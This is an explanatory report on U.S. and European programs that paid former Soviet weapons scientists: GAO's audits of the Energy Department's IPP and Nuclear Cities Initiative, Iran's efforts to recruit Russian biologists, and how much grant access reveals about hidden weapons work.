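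The 54 percent are people who did not claim weapons experience, and some of them may have had it. CRDF and the ISTC had codes for many kinds of weapons work but none for a person without any, so a blank could mean that a scientist had no experience or did not want to say. But an institute that wanted a grant had a reason to exaggerate its scientists' weapons experience. It is hard to know which error was larger.

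The Energy Department replied that payment data from all its projects showed that most participants did have weapons experience. This could be true even if GAO counted correctly, because GAO's sample of projects was not random and covered only 38 percent of the 16,770 people the program claimed to have supported. The department would be right if just over 52 percent of the others had weapons experience. But the department had not collected lists of participants before 2000, so it is hard to see how it could have known about everyone. GAO also doubted that the department had enough time to analyze all the records before replying.

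The number of jobs was even less reliable. The department claimed that IPP had helped create 2,790 private-sector jobs, but an addition error had inflated the total by 10. The figure came from an unaudited survey of companies and institutes. An official at one large company told GAO that he had estimated his number by dividing what the company spent at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of an engineer in its Moscow office.

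GAO reviewed 48 of the 50 projects behind the claim and could not confirm many of the jobs. The department had counted 350 jobs at the Institute for Nuclear Research, near Moscow, and at others involved in the same projects. Officials at the institute knew of no more than 160 there, most of them part-time. The department had also credited 510 jobs to a project on thorium reactor fuel, but a separate department contract had paid for over 400 of them. By 2007, no more than 12 people were still doing related work. By the department's own count, 898 of the jobs it claimed were part-time.

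The department said it had since confirmed the number at the nuclear research institute, and that GAO had turned down its offer of more documents. GAO replied that the officials who made the offer had said they were not the source of the number and could not support it.

### Why ten reviews were not enough

The reviewers had very little independent information. Each scientist declared his own weapons experience, then his director and the ministry above the institute certified it in turn. The Russian government refused to give the ISTC résumés, and three American laboratory officials said that Russian law did not allow them to ask about people's backgrounds. These officials relied on anecdotes and their personal knowledge of the scientists.

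Many of the reviewers also thought that checking scientists' backgrounds was someone else's job. Senior officials at five laboratories said they had neither the time nor the means to do it and considered it mainly the department's responsibility. The department usually checked only the key scientists and a few people working with them. CRDF said its contract did not require it to validate anyone's background, and the ISTC relied on the institute's certificate. Only the STCU interviewed a sample of participants each year.

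The laboratories did not agree on a minimum share of weapons scientists. Representatives of five said they aimed for at least 50 percent, and a representative of another had never heard of a minimum.

Every project file GAO examined contained the department's full assessment of export controls, which covered what the Russians might learn from the project, but none contained a written analysis of the participants' weapons backgrounds.

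Even a good review would soon have been out of date, because work could start months or more after the proposal. The proposal for a $1 million project to find useful biological compounds in Russia listed 27 people, but the project eventually paid 152. GAO found no sign that the department had reviewed the newcomers. On a project to develop straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, the department reviewed 18 people, but only 5 of them were among the 24 who received money. CRDF did not report such changes to the department because it expected the laboratories to do so.

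The reviews and payment procedures also delayed payments. Up to seven offices and organizations handled each one, and scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes GAO interviewed had waited between three months and a year to be paid. On one project, the American company had to pay the Russians' salaries until the department released its funds. By September 2007 IPP had about $30 million in unspent money, more than Congress had given it for the whole year. The scientists most tempted by foreign offers probably couldn't wait a year to be paid, so the delays may have made the program less useful to the people it was most meant to reach.

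Talking to the participants did expose bad projects. An official at one laboratory was confident that a $250,000 project on microorganisms was supporting former biological weapons scientists. When GAO visited in July 2007, the Russian project leader said that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on biological weapons, and the department canceled the project that month.

In 2005 the Defense Contract Audit Agency found that 90 percent of the participants in another project, on detecting biological contamination, had no weapons experience. The laboratory said the auditors were "just plain wrong" and that the scientists had been told not to discuss their weapons work. That is a reasonable objection, although GAO found that the project leader and others had been free to declare such work to CRDF. But in 2006 the department, the State Department and the audit agency agreed that asking about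 weapons backgrounds during a financial audit was counterproductive, which discouraged one of the few checks that did not depend on an institute's paperwork.

### Should the program have paid younger scientists?

The Energy Department pointed out that its rules did not exclude younger scientists. It said that some projects could not succeed without them, and that successful projects attracted the older weapons scientists. Officials at Lawrence Livermore, which, like Los Alamos, designs American nuclear weapons, argued that IPP should include scientists of any age because weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next. A Los Alamos representative wanted to engage people born in 1980 or later.

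The Livermore officials had a point about places like Sarov, where a young physicist in 2007 could learn from experienced bomb designers. Their argument is less convincing for institutes that had given up weapons work, because young scientists there were not learning to build weapons. The department maintained that the overwhelming majority of institutes in the program had given up such work. It told GAO that only one of the institutes the auditors had visited still did it, but GAO said more than one did.

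GAO objected that grants could prolong the problem they were meant to solve. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes said that IPP helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. If an institute still worked on weapons, the United States could be helping it train the next generation of weapons scientists.

The Livermore argument also gives the program no natural end, since there will always be another generation. In September 2007 department officials told GAO that they did not need an exit strategy, but by November the department conceded that it should think more about one for Russia. It aimed to support 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015 and to create private-sector jobs for 11,000 by 2019. Both targets were based on a 1991 estimate of 60,000 people at risk, though the department had accepted in 2006 that the number had fallen to about 35,000. It was also paying for 35 projects at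 17 institutes that the State Department considered able to manage without American help.

A senior department official said that IPP had expanded into new areas to stay relevant. One was Libya. By May 2007 the department had spent about $934,000 on its work with Libya, 97 percent of it at American laboratories. GAO objected that the department was ignoring its own practice of applying the 35 percent cap to each project. The department answered that the cap covered the program as a whole, and that Libya was already paying its own scientists. Libya's payments are a fair reason for spending so little in the country, but they also mean that the program was no longer doing what Congress had set it up to do, which was to supplement the pay of scientists whose own government could not afford them.

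### Did the money keep weapons institutes alive?

IPP's harshest critics thought it was paying for the weapons it was meant to make less dangerous. The 1999 audit had found that some recipients were still working on Russian WMD programs. *US Report Criticises Programme to Help Russian Scientists* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999) quotes Senator Jesse Helms, who commissioned the audit, complaining that Americans were paying people who worked on "poison gas, biological agents and new nuclear weapons designs." *Subsidizing Russia's nuclear scientists* (Waller, 1999) made the same charge and called the program directionless and wasteful.

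Officials at three institutes told GAO that IPP had saved their institute or one of its laboratories from closing, and a representative of Sarov said the situation there would have been a disaster without the program.

The Arms Control Association's article treats this as a success because the bomb designers might otherwise have scattered, which is also why the American government accepted it at the ISTC. Like the ISTC's officials, the article defends paying people who still worked part-time on Russian weapons. It adds that a scientist good enough for the defense establishment to keep may be exactly the person a donor should not leave for others to hire. But it does not extend this defense to offensive chemical and biological work, which treaties banned.

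Congress made almost the same distinction later in 1999. It barred payments to anyone currently working on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles to deliver them, but not to people working on nuclear warheads.

This defense was strong in 1999, when the Russian state could not pay its designers properly, but much weaker by 2007. Officials at 14 of the 22 institutes said that salaries were arriving regularly and that there was little danger of scientists leaving for countries of concern. A senior official at Russia's atomic energy agency told GAO that IPP was no longer relevant. The department said the recovery was uneven and many institutes were still vulnerable. That may have been true, but it was a reason to find out which ones, and the department did not begin to study this systematically until around 2007.

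### The Bushehr dispute

In January 2008, Robinson presented GAO's findings to a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 2008). Two weeks later, the full committee questioned Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman about IPP's payments to institutes that were also supplying technology and expertise for the nuclear power plant Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran, according to Arnaudo in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*.

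John Dingell, the committee's chairman, asked whether American money could end up funding the Bushehr work if the department did not watch it closely. Bodman said the programs were not helping Iran's nuclear program and that IPP paid scientists only after they delivered a product. Dingell then asked whether the money went to an institute's overhead or to particular contracts, and Bodman admitted he did not know.

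Paying for results makes it harder for a scientist to collect an IPP salary while actually working on Bushehr. It does not stop grants from indirectly supporting an institute's other work, because IPP let institutes spend some of the project money on running costs. An institute that uses a grant to pay its heating bill has more of its own money for everything else. This is true of any grant to an institute with other customers, and it does not show that American money made a difference to Bushehr, a Russian project that did not depend on IPP grants.

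Representative Ed Markey asked whether IPP violated a 2005 amendment he had co-written, which prohibited direct or indirect transfers of nuclear technology or assistance to countries that sponsor terrorism. Bodman did not know that either, and he asked a senior department official to look into both questions. Since IPP sent money to Russian institutes rather than technology to Iran, whether it violated the amendment would depend on how broadly one reads "indirect."

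IPP's law barred the department from funding an institute if the energy secretary determined that it had been in contact about WMD with a country of concern. A contract for a civilian power plant would not obviously count. An institute with such a contract had found the kind of civilian business that IPP was trying to create, but its customer was one of the countries the program had been set up to keep weapons scientists away from.

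## Creating civilian jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities

IPP looked for business for particular institutes. A second Energy Department program, the Nuclear Cities Initiative (NCI), tried to change the economies of whole towns. It began in 1998, when Russia planned to shrink its nuclear weapons complex and needed work for the people it would lay off. Russian officials said the closed cities would need 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs over the next several years. NCI had created about 1,600 by the time it ended in September 2006, according to its supporters.

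### Towns with one employer

In May 2001 GAO reported Minatom's estimate that 760,000 people lived in its ten nuclear cities. About 122,000 of them worked for the main nuclear enterprises, and the rest included their families, teachers and support staff. If the state stopped paying an institute, the whole town suffered. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Opening the Closed Cities of the Soviet Union* (2010) reports that the director of the weapons institute in Snezhinsk, the former Chelyabinsk-70, killed himself in 1996 because he could not pay his staff.

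Around 2000, Minatom expected to lay off 35,000 people by 2005, about half its weapons workforce. It estimated that creating jobs for them and clearing out old weapons buildings for new businesses would cost about $1 billion, or nearly $29,000 per person. Research grants were much cheaper because the scientists already had laboratories and knew how to do the work. Someone who left a warhead plant needed a new employer, and a private firm could not easily bring its managers or customers into a closed city.

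Few residents knew anything about business. Gennady Pshakin, a nuclear scientist with long experience of these cities, said that weapons scientists had founded at most about ten successful companies. Some of his colleagues left to sell Coca-Cola, and some of them came back. Elizabeth Turpen, a former Senate aide, pointed out that the skills of the people who worried Washington most, such as specialists in bomb triggers, were especially hard to sell.

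### What NCI did in Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk

The American and Russian energy ministers, Bill Richardson and Yevgeniy Adamov, signed the Nuclear Cities Initiative (NCI) agreement on 22 September 1998, according to NTI's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities*. The program covered all ten cities but started with three. It could work only in the municipal part of each city, outside the secret institutes and plants. The U.S. Energy Department hoped that businesses would grow there and that Russia would gradually shrink the restricted areas.

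The table shows the main projects in each city and the money the department had set aside for them by December 2000, including American laboratories' overhead.

| City | Role in the weapons complex | Main projects | Projects canceled by early 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov | Warhead design and assembly | Computing center ($4.3 million), buildings for making dialysis equipment ($1.5 million) | None |
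| Snezhinsk | Warhead design | Computing center ($2.6 million), bar-code company ($395,000), oil-well perforators ($167,000) | Fiber optics, bottle plant |
| Zheleznogorsk | Plutonium production | Study for a rare-earth metals foundry ($300,000), medical bandages ($275,000) | Canola oil, mercury lamp recycling |

The perforators, which use explosives to punch holes in an oil well's lining, were a partial answer to Turpen's question. But by 2001, only one of the eight projects meant to become lasting businesses had created any jobs. Six employees of the weapons institute in Snezhinsk had left to start a company that sold and serviced bar-code equipment.

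In Zheleznogorsk, the department spent about $114,000 on a plan to grow canola for oil. The weapons institute liked the idea, but the mayor preferred barley, which could feed livestock and make beer and vodka that the city could tax. When the American in charge of the project tried to promote it, she was refused entry to the city. The lamp project failed because Minatom would not move the recycling technology out of the restricted area, where NCI was not allowed to work.

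### The Avangard plant and the Sarov computing center

Avangard, a plant in Sarov that assembled and dismantled warheads, was the program's best-known project. NCI paid to move a mile-long concrete fence inside the city so that some former weapons buildings would be outside the restricted area, according to the International Reporting Project, an American journalism program. Richardson came to open the new business park in August 2000. A Western company planned to make disposable parts for kidney dialysis there because Avangard had been making dialysis machines for several years. The company expected to hire about 150 of the plant's weapons workers full-time and thought it might eventually employ 1,000.

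Moving the fence put the buildings outside the plant's restricted area, but they were still inside a closed city, so foreign managers needed permission to reach them. When GAO's auditors went to Sarov a month after the opening and asked to see Avangard, the Russians refused.

The computing center began with 16 high-speed computers that had ended up in Sarov's weapons institute after a Western manufacturer sold them to Russia in violation of American export law. Minatom agreed to move them to a new civilian center if NCI helped pay for it. By the end of 2000 NCI had spent about $1.2 million on the center, where weapons scientists wrote software and did computer modeling, mostly for Los Alamos. They worked there part-time and kept their jobs and salaries at the weapons institute.

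The department estimated that the center could employ more than 500 people by 2005 if it found enough commercial customers. The center won a pilot contract from an international bank. NCI paid $40,000 for a trial in which four of the center's scientists worked on test problems for an American engineering software company. The company signed a commercial contract in March 2001.

A major American computer company had already created jobs in Sarov without help from the US government. Over seven years it increased its staff of former weapons scientists there from fewer than 10 to about 100. They had left the weapons institute, worked full-time and earned up to three times their old pay. The company achieved a better result than the computing center, but took longer. It also started with a Russian-speaking employee who knew which skills the city had, whereas NCI often chose a product first and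 then looked for a buyer.

### GAO's 2001 review

By December 2000 NCI had spent $15.9 million, of which $11.2 million, or 70 percent, had stayed in the United States. Most of that went to the national laboratories, which spent three quarters of their share on overhead and staff. The department called these start-up costs. Minatom's first deputy minister said he had expected 65 percent of the money to reach Russia.

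The department said its projects employed about 370 people, mostly part-time. That works out to about $43,000 per job, well above Minatom's estimate for creating a new job and clearing space for it. Most of the scientists NCI paid were still working on Russian weapons. The ISTC allowed this too, but NCI was also supposed to help people leave the weapons complex.

About half of the 26 projects were not designed to create jobs for weapons scientists. Some paid for school exchanges and medical equipment, which the department said would make the cities more attractive to investors. None of the business representatives GAO asked said such improvements would make them more likely to invest.

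NCI also gave the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development $1.5 million to set up small-business lending in the three cities. By February 2001 the bank had made 279 loans, averaging $3,879. Most borrowers in Snezhinsk ran shops or wholesale businesses. The first deputy minister complained that butcher and flower shops were no solution for weapons scientists, and that interest rates were about 38 percent. Bomb designers were unlikely to open such shops, but about a third of the Snezhinsk borrowers were former institute engineers, physicists or computer specialists. The loans made sense for a town with only one big employer, which needed small ones too, but they were a poor way to reach the most dangerous experts.

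Poor planning made things worse. The department approved early projects without a full review so that it could start quickly, and it had no target for the number of jobs. In 1999 its officials thought the program might cost $600 million over five years, but Congress never provided money on that scale. For 2001, Congress told the department to spend no more than 49 percent of NCI's budget in the United States.

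### Why investors stayed away

Foreign visitors had to apply at least 45 days in advance. The department listed 25 requests that Russia refused between 1999 and early 2001, including those for a US senator and a member of the House, although Russia later approved many of them. Minatom called the problem greatly exaggerated and said hundreds of people had visited Russia for the program. Even so, an investor whose machinery broke down could not wait six weeks to send an engineer. Businesses also disliked the remote locations and Russia's weak economy.

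The weapons institutes had their own reasons to limit civilian work. Elena Sokova, a Russian-born nonproliferation expert, said that senior managers in Snezhinsk wanted no more than 15 percent of their staff in civilian work, because designers who left weapons research would lose their skills. One employee told her that the director was happy to let Sarov try civilian work first while Snezhinsk kept its defense mission. Higher oil prices later let the state pay for that mission. By 2010 a junior scientist at some of the institutes earned $1,000 a month and had little reason to risk a career on a new company.

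### The European and British programs

Italian officials proposed spending about $50 million over five years on a European Nuclear Cities Initiative for Sarov and Snezhinsk. They doubted the cities could support lasting businesses soon, so they wanted to hire older weapons scientists to work on environmental and energy problems for European customers. By December 2000 they had a list of 34 possible projects, each expected to create 20 to 50 jobs. Funding was still uncertain, partly because some European governments did not think unemployed Russian scientists were a serious threat and preferred to spend money on securing nuclear material.

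Britain's program reported much better results than NCI. It gave investment grants to commercial projects in six of the closed cities, including NCI's three, and planned to create 2,345 jobs there by 2012, according to the UK government's *Global Threat Reduction Programme*. The target was for at least 55 percent of the jobs to go to former nuclear weapons scientists and technicians, and by about 2010 the actual share was around 65 percent. By the end of 2012 the program had helped more than 2,000 people in the Russian cities into new careers, according to Army Technology, a trade publication.

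Some of the British grants helped existing companies expand. A maker of heating units in Zheleznogorsk added 71 jobs, 42 of them for former employees of the plutonium plant. A smaller firm in Sarov that had grown out of the weapons institute hired 10 former weapons workers to make vibration monitors. These companies already had products to sell and managers who lived in Russia, so they avoided some of the difficulties NCI's foreign investors faced.

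The British figures may be too high, because governments often count jobs that a growing company would have created anyway, and GAO could not confirm many of the jobs that IPP claimed. Britain also benefited from a stronger Russian economy for much of its program. Still, it made new grants in closed cities until March 2010, more than three years after NCI had ended, so fences and permits evidently slowed job creation but did not prevent it.

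### The liability dispute

NCI's agreement expired in September 2003. The United States refused to renew it unless Russia exempted Americans working on NCI from liability for any damage they caused. The United States made the same demand for a program to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium. Russia rejected the demand but agreed to allow three more years to finish existing projects, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Program Expires*.

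Kenneth Luongo called liability "a red herring." His nonprofit, the Russian-American Nuclear Security Advisory Council, claims credit for the idea of NCI. He pointed out that the program had run for five years without an exemption, and he thought its opponents in the US government had used the issue to kill it. Turpen thought instead that NCI got caught up in negotiations over the plutonium program, which needed liability protection because it involved large manufacturing plants.

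Turpen is probably right about how the dispute started, since a disaster at a plutonium plant could cost far more than any accident likely to happen in a programmers' office. But liability does not fully explain why NCI ended. In September 2006 the two governments reached a compromise on the plutonium program that the Americans said would also apply to later programs, yet both governments still let NCI expire that month. Some officials on both sides thought Russia no longer needed it, and members of Congress had grown impatient with how few jobs it had created.

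### Did it make the weapons complex smaller?

NCI's supporters said that it had helped close the Avangard warhead plant in Sarov. Arms Control Today reported that the plant had become a computer center, but this seems to confuse two projects, because GAO described Avangard's buildings as space for dialysis equipment and other businesses. Russia had announced its own plan to shrink the weapons complex and asked for American help, so the decision to cut was Russia's. NCI may have made it easier to empty some of Avangard's buildings by finding a use for them. It is unknown whether Russia would otherwise have kept them for weapons work.

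Even people sympathetic to the program claimed at most a small reduction in the Russian weapons complex. Carnegie Corporation of New York, which had given Luongo's group about $768,000, concluded that the complex had not become significantly smaller. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist whose center had worked with the group, said there had been a small reduction. NCI's 1,600 jobs would have covered less than 5 percent of the 35,000 layoffs Minatom had planned, so any large cut must have depended mainly on Russian decisions and money.

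Foreign money had a clearer effect on plutonium production, where removing a specific obstacle did more to shrink the weapons complex than a general offer to create jobs did. According to the UK government, Russia could not close its last three reactors making weapons-grade plutonium without replacing the heat and electricity they supplied to Zheleznogorsk and Seversk. An American-led program provided replacements. Hugh Chalmers of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research group, thought the reactor at Zheleznogorsk might not have closed without Britain's contribution, because Congress required some foreign funding before it would release American money.

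Closing the reactors and the plants that processed their fuel would put thousands more people out of work. NCI had planned to help them by expanding to Seversk, according to the Energy Department's 2005 account in the National Research Council's *Innovating for Profit in Russia* (2006). But the expansion depended on a new agreement with Russia, and the two countries never reached one.

In 2009 the closed cities still relied heavily on nuclear work. At least five of them had large stores of weapons-grade material, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia’s nuclear complex* (2009). Five cities were also helping to turn at least 30 tons of uranium from dismantled warheads into reactor fuel each year for the United States, which had agreed in 1993 to buy it.

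## Using grants to see inside weapons institutes

A 1972 treaty bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons program with tens of thousands of employees. After 1992, Western governments learned much about what remained of that program by paying its scientists to do civilian research. Foreign partners worked in once-secret laboratories, got to know the staff, and sometimes heard when a colleague had left or when Iran had made contact. But they saw only what Russia was willing to show them, and the military laboratories stayed closed to them.

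### Biopreparat and the failed inspections

The nominally civilian part of the program was Biopreparat, the pharmaceutical complex where Alibek had been a deputy director. In *Toxic Archipelago*, a Stimson Center study, Smithson (1999) counts about fifty Biopreparat sites. The civilian cover fooled even some of the staff. One institute director told her that he had worked for about two years before he realized his research was for weapons. After officials told him more, the KGB forbade him to attend conferences abroad.

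This history made the institutes hard for outsiders to judge. A weapons laboratory that had passed for a drug maker in the 1980s could do it again, so a visitor who saw people working on vaccines could not conclude that the weapons work had stopped.

In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention, ordered the weapons work to stop, and agreed to let American and British inspectors in. They visited ten Russian sites, and Russian teams visited eight in the United States. The visits became hostile, and none took place in Russia after 1994. Inspections were difficult partly because the same equipment can make medicines or weapons. When Russian inspectors toured American commercial plants in February 1994, they treated idle fermentation tanks as a sign of weapons capacity.

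The grant programs made no accusations, and according to Smithson, they gained access to closed institutes partly because governments had deliberately kept them separate from the dispute over the treaty. Institute directors also had a reason to welcome foreign scientists who brought money, while inspectors could only cause them trouble.

### What each stage of a grant reveals

A donor first sees the proposal, which lists scientists' names and specialties. In biology, however, Biopreparat, which had run much of the weapons program, reviewed at least some institutes' proposals before they went further, ostensibly to protect defense secrets. It therefore helped decide which of its scientists foreigners would hear about.

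Even screened proposals could show a knowledgeable reader some of what the institutes had worked on in the past. In 1995 Alibek, by then in the United States, saw a full list of the proposals from Biopreparat scientists. He said about half described research the scientists had already done, at least in part, and he thought they were cheating the donors. American officials knew this could happen but saw some benefit in paying scientists to repeat secret work openly, because outside experts could then examine it and the results could be published.

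The ISTC's board also required an active Western partner for every biological project, partly to make sure that the research was civilian, but it had no such rule for chemistry. Partners who rarely visited would not have helped much, but ISTC staff also made more than 200 technical monitoring trips in 1997 and 1998, across all fields. When one institute refused to show them the rooms where it kept project equipment, the ISTC stopped payments until the institute cooperated, a form of pressure that the American and British inspectors had lacked.

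Joint experiments gave the closest view. From 1997 to 1999 the Pentagon spent $5.5 million on research into dangerous diseases with two leading Biopreparat institutes, Vector and Obolensk. The American terms required US scientists to be in the laboratory for key experiments, and throughout the work in riskier projects. The National Academy of Sciences had warned that the ISTC's usual 20 days' notice before an inspection was inadequate for this research, because negotiators had designed it mainly for financial checks in the closed nuclear cities.

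People who work together for months also talk to each other, and the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) reports that American participants came to think these relationships might play a powerful role in preventing proliferation. On several occasions, the relationships led US officials to discover entire institutes that they had not known were part of the biological weapons program, and that audits of known projects would not have found.

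Some conservative members of Congress objected that joint work on dangerous diseases could help Russia keep its weapons teams together. Anne Harrington of the State Department replied that Russia would study these diseases anyway, and that it was better for Americans to work with the key scientists and steer them toward peaceful research. In April 2000, GAO warned that expanding the program brought new risks. The Defense, Energy and State Departments answered that "the benefits far outweigh the remaining risks," according to the Acronym Institute (2000), a British disarmament group.

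Harrington's argument is persuasive if Russia would have kept the teams anyway. But here, as at the nuclear institutes, some teams may have stayed together only because of a grant.

### What visitors learned at Vector and Obolensk

Vector, in Siberia, had developed viruses as weapons, and Obolensk, near Moscow, had worked on bacteria. By 1999 Vector was so open that an ISTC employee said it "does not have a day without guests." Many came from the World Health Organization, which had several joint projects there and had made Vector one of the world's two official stores of smallpox virus. Vector's director, Lev Sandakhchiev, wanted to turn it into an international research center.

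Visitors could see what was replacing the weapons work. Companies that had grown out of Vector made diagnostic tests and an enriched milk product for children, and packaged imported medicines for the Russian market. Obolensk was slower to change because its senior managers could not decide whether it should remain a government institute. It had produced one significant company, which had captured over 40 percent of the Russian market for the nutrients laboratories use to grow microbes.

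Contact also exposed dangers unrelated to emigration. Opening Vector's main virus store required at least three people, but guards at the biological institutes were getting only part of their pay. The United States put $1.5 million into better security and record-keeping for Vector's virus collection and planned to spend a similar amount at Obolensk.

Frequent visits did not produce a reliable account of who had left Vector. Smithson reports that it had 4,000 employees in 1990 and 2,000 in 1999, while Issues in Science and Technology gives an estimate that it had already lost 3,500 between the late 1980s and 1994. Both could be right if Vector had been much larger before 1990 or had hired people back.

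Smithson's interviews are the best published account of these institutes from that time. But the ISTC helped arrange her meetings with biologists, and it could offer only its own grantees. Nearly all of them spoke anonymously. They had good reason to sound grateful and to say they were finished with weapons, so their statements about their own intentions are weak evidence. They are more believable on matters that reflected badly on the program, such as which institutes had staff who went to Iran.

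### Iran's offers

In December 1998, the New York Times article *Iranians, Bioweapons in Mind, Lure Needy Ex-Soviet Scientists* (Miller and Broad, 1998) described how Iran was recruiting biologists in the former Soviet Union. More than a dozen veterans of the germ weapons program told the reporters about contacts with Iran, and two said Iranians had explicitly asked them to help make biological weapons.

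An approach usually began with a fax from an Iranian scientist or a call from a Russian colleague, followed by a visit. The visitors talked vaguely about scientific cooperation and hinted at large sums of money. Later they invited the Russians to Tehran and became more open about what they wanted.

| Institute | What the Iranians did | How the institute or its staff responded |
|---|---|---|
| Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, a former anthrax weapons plant | Sent middlemen in 1991 who posed as private entrepreneurs | The director broke off contact |
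| Institute of Phytopathology, Golitsino, which had worked on crop diseases | Sent a five-man delegation in 1997 | A senior scientist declined to go to Tehran, but three colleagues went |
| Shemyakin and Ovchinnikov Institute, Moscow | Made several visits from 1997 on and invited younger researchers to teach in Tehran for a year or more | The deputy head refused his own invitation and offered to train Iranian students in Russia |
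| Vector | Asked for broad technical cooperation and dangerous strains | Refused both, but sold Iran hepatitis tests |

Most of the scientists said no, but Russian scientists told the reporters that at least five colleagues had gone to work in Iran and that others did research for Tehran from home. An Iranian diplomat denied that his country was hiring Russians for germ warfare and said that foreign scientists there did only peaceful research. Some experts thought the stories were exaggerated, but the director of one biological institute and more than one US official told Smithson that the article was accurate.

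Two of the refusals suggest that Western contacts made a difference. The senior scientist at Golitsino feared endangering his growing ties with Western scientists and companies. The deputy head of the Shemyakin institute asked a friend in the Russian science ministry for advice, and the friend warned him that an Iranian visa in his passport would not improve his chances of working with Americans. Both men also had reason to be wary because the Iranians would not say clearly what they wanted.

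Grants cannot explain all the refusals. Miller and Broad report that Iran first tried to recruit from the leading laboratories soon after the 1991 Gulf War, before any Western program was paying scientists, and mostly failed. It then turned to smaller institutes. The ISTC's biological grants at first went mainly to Vector and Obolensk, so for some years the donors had their best view of places where recruiters had already had little success.

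Americans could also learn little about the rest of the institute from one scientist's refusal. A scientist at Golitsino had declined, but according to a Moscow newspaper cited in Issues in Science and Technology, the director there led a delegation to Tehran in 1998 and gave the Iranians information about using plant diseases to destroy crops.

When US intelligence learned of an approach, American officials went to the institute and threatened to end all its US and ISTC funding if it worked with countries like Iran. They gave this warning to about ten biological institutes. The institutes took the threat seriously because they had money to lose. The grants also gave scientists someone to tell when a recruiter called. US officials said many more scientists had reported Iranian contacts than the journalists had met. But the threat also encouraged people to report the offers they had refused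 and keep quiet about any they had accepted.

Another case shows how little an institute's own records might reveal. The reporters had heard that a Moscow biologist was teaching in Iran for two months. His institute said he was on an extended vacation that had nothing to do with Iran, but when the reporters telephoned his mother, she said he was in Iran.

Some contact with Iran was open and legitimate. In May 1997 the Russian government sponsored a biotechnology fair in Tehran, and more than 100 leading biologists from former weapons institutes attended, including some from Vector and Obolensk. A donor who learned that a grantee had been to Tehran would therefore still have needed to find out what he did there.

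### The laboratories and people donors could not see

Four military laboratories, at Kirov, Sergiev Posad, Yekaterinburg and St Petersburg, were central to the Soviet biological weapons program. By the end of 1999 they had refused American and British inspectors for seven years, and no grant program had reached their scientists. ISTC staff estimated that there were 13 to 15 core institutes and that they had a relationship with all but two. Since grants had reached none of the four military laboratories, the estimate probably left out at least two of them.

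Smithson was hopeful that grants would open the Russian military's biological sites to outsiders, which diplomacy had failed to do. The military scientists had heard how well their Biopreparat colleagues were doing from grants and had begun to show interest in joint projects. In December 1998 American and Russian officers agreed in principle to visit each other's biological defense sites. A year later they were still discussing terms for the first visit, in which Russians would go to Fort Detrick in Maryland.

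An ISTC employee told Smithson that because host governments could hold back proposals, the center "has no way of knowing" that an institute they kept secret had been involved in weapons work. At institutes that did take part, access was sometimes irregular, and visitors mostly saw the laboratories where their own projects were under way.

Donors also saw much more of the scientists than of the officials above them. General Yuri Kalinin had run Biopreparat since 1979 and was still in charge twenty years later. Anatolii Kuntsevich, the first head of the presidential committee responsible for ending the chemical and biological programs, lost his job in April 1994 after he was suspected of agreeing to sell chemical weapons ingredients and equipment to a Syrian laboratory. A foreign researcher at Vector or Obolensk probably would not have heard about such a deal.

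People who had already left the institutes were the hardest to follow. According to Smithson's figures, five biological institutes, including Vector and Obolensk, shrank by about 4,900 employees between 1990 and 1999. Roughly 300 former Biopreparat scientists are known to have emigrated. Most of the others who left probably stayed in Russia, where some found work in biotechnology companies, banks or computing.

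Nobody had counted moves to states suspected of wanting biological weapons, and donors heard about them mostly from former colleagues of those who left. Russian biologists told Smithson about people who had gone to Iran to teach or do AIDS research, including one from Obolensk who later came back. Another scientist knew of a colleague from Vector who had gone to Iran, and of several people from a Moscow radio-technology institute who had gone to North Korea. The biologists were convinced that their colleagues did not know Iran might want them for weapons work. In most cases they gave no dates, so it is unclear whether these people left before or after their institutes received grants.

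According to the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism*, Alibek made a more alarming claim, telling US intelligence agencies that several specialists had gone to Iraq and North Korea. He had left Russia in the fall of 1992, so he could have known firsthand about only the earliest departures.

Estimates also differed on how many people a donor needed to know. The Arms Control Association's *Building a Forward Line of Defense* cites estimates of 5,000 to 10,000 biological scientists with relevant skills, while Schweitzer put the number who posed a real risk at about 25,000. Alibek thought only about 100 could make a biological weapon from start to finish. In 1998 the ISTC was paying 1,055 biologists. If Alibek was right, donors could not tell whether these included nearly all of the most dangerous experts or very few, because they had no list of who those experts were.

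### What access can count as evidence of

Verification means checking whether a state is keeping a promise. Inspectors start from the state's declaration of what it has, and they need the right to look in places where they suspect it is hiding something. A grant provides visibility, which is knowledge of the people and rooms that the host has agreed to show, but it gives no right to look elsewhere.

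Access to an institute can provide good evidence that particular scientists are present, that they are doing the work they declared, and that the institute is getting richer or poorer. The evidence is better if a visitor stays for months, because it is hard to keep up a pretense in front of a competent colleague every day. Smithson makes this argument about joint laboratories, which she considers a very unlikely place for weapons work.

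But a state with something to hide would use another building. If Russia had been running a secret program at Kirov, Vector could have looked the same to visitors, with the same projects and the same guests. Visits to Vector therefore provide almost no evidence about whether Kirov had such a program.

A visit that finds nothing might be only weak evidence that a state has no hidden program. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such a program exists. If it does, there is a 20 percent chance that it is at an institute the donor visits, and visitors there would notice it half the time. They would therefore miss an existing program 90 percent of the time, so a report that they found nothing should lower the donor's estimate only from 50 to about 47 percent. More visits to the same places would help a little, but access to Kirov would help much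 more.

United Nations inspectors learned of a Russian deal with Iraq because they had the right to search the buyer's files, which grant partners do not have. In the fall of 1997 they found a confidential document in an Iraqi ministry describing negotiations with an official Russian delegation. The negotiations had ended in July 1995 with the sale of a 5,000-liter fermentation vessel. Iraq said the vessel was for making animal feed, but it had earlier used a similar plant to produce biological weapons. It is not known whether Russia ever delivered the vessel. When the inspectors found the document, the ISTC had been working with Russian biologists for about three years.

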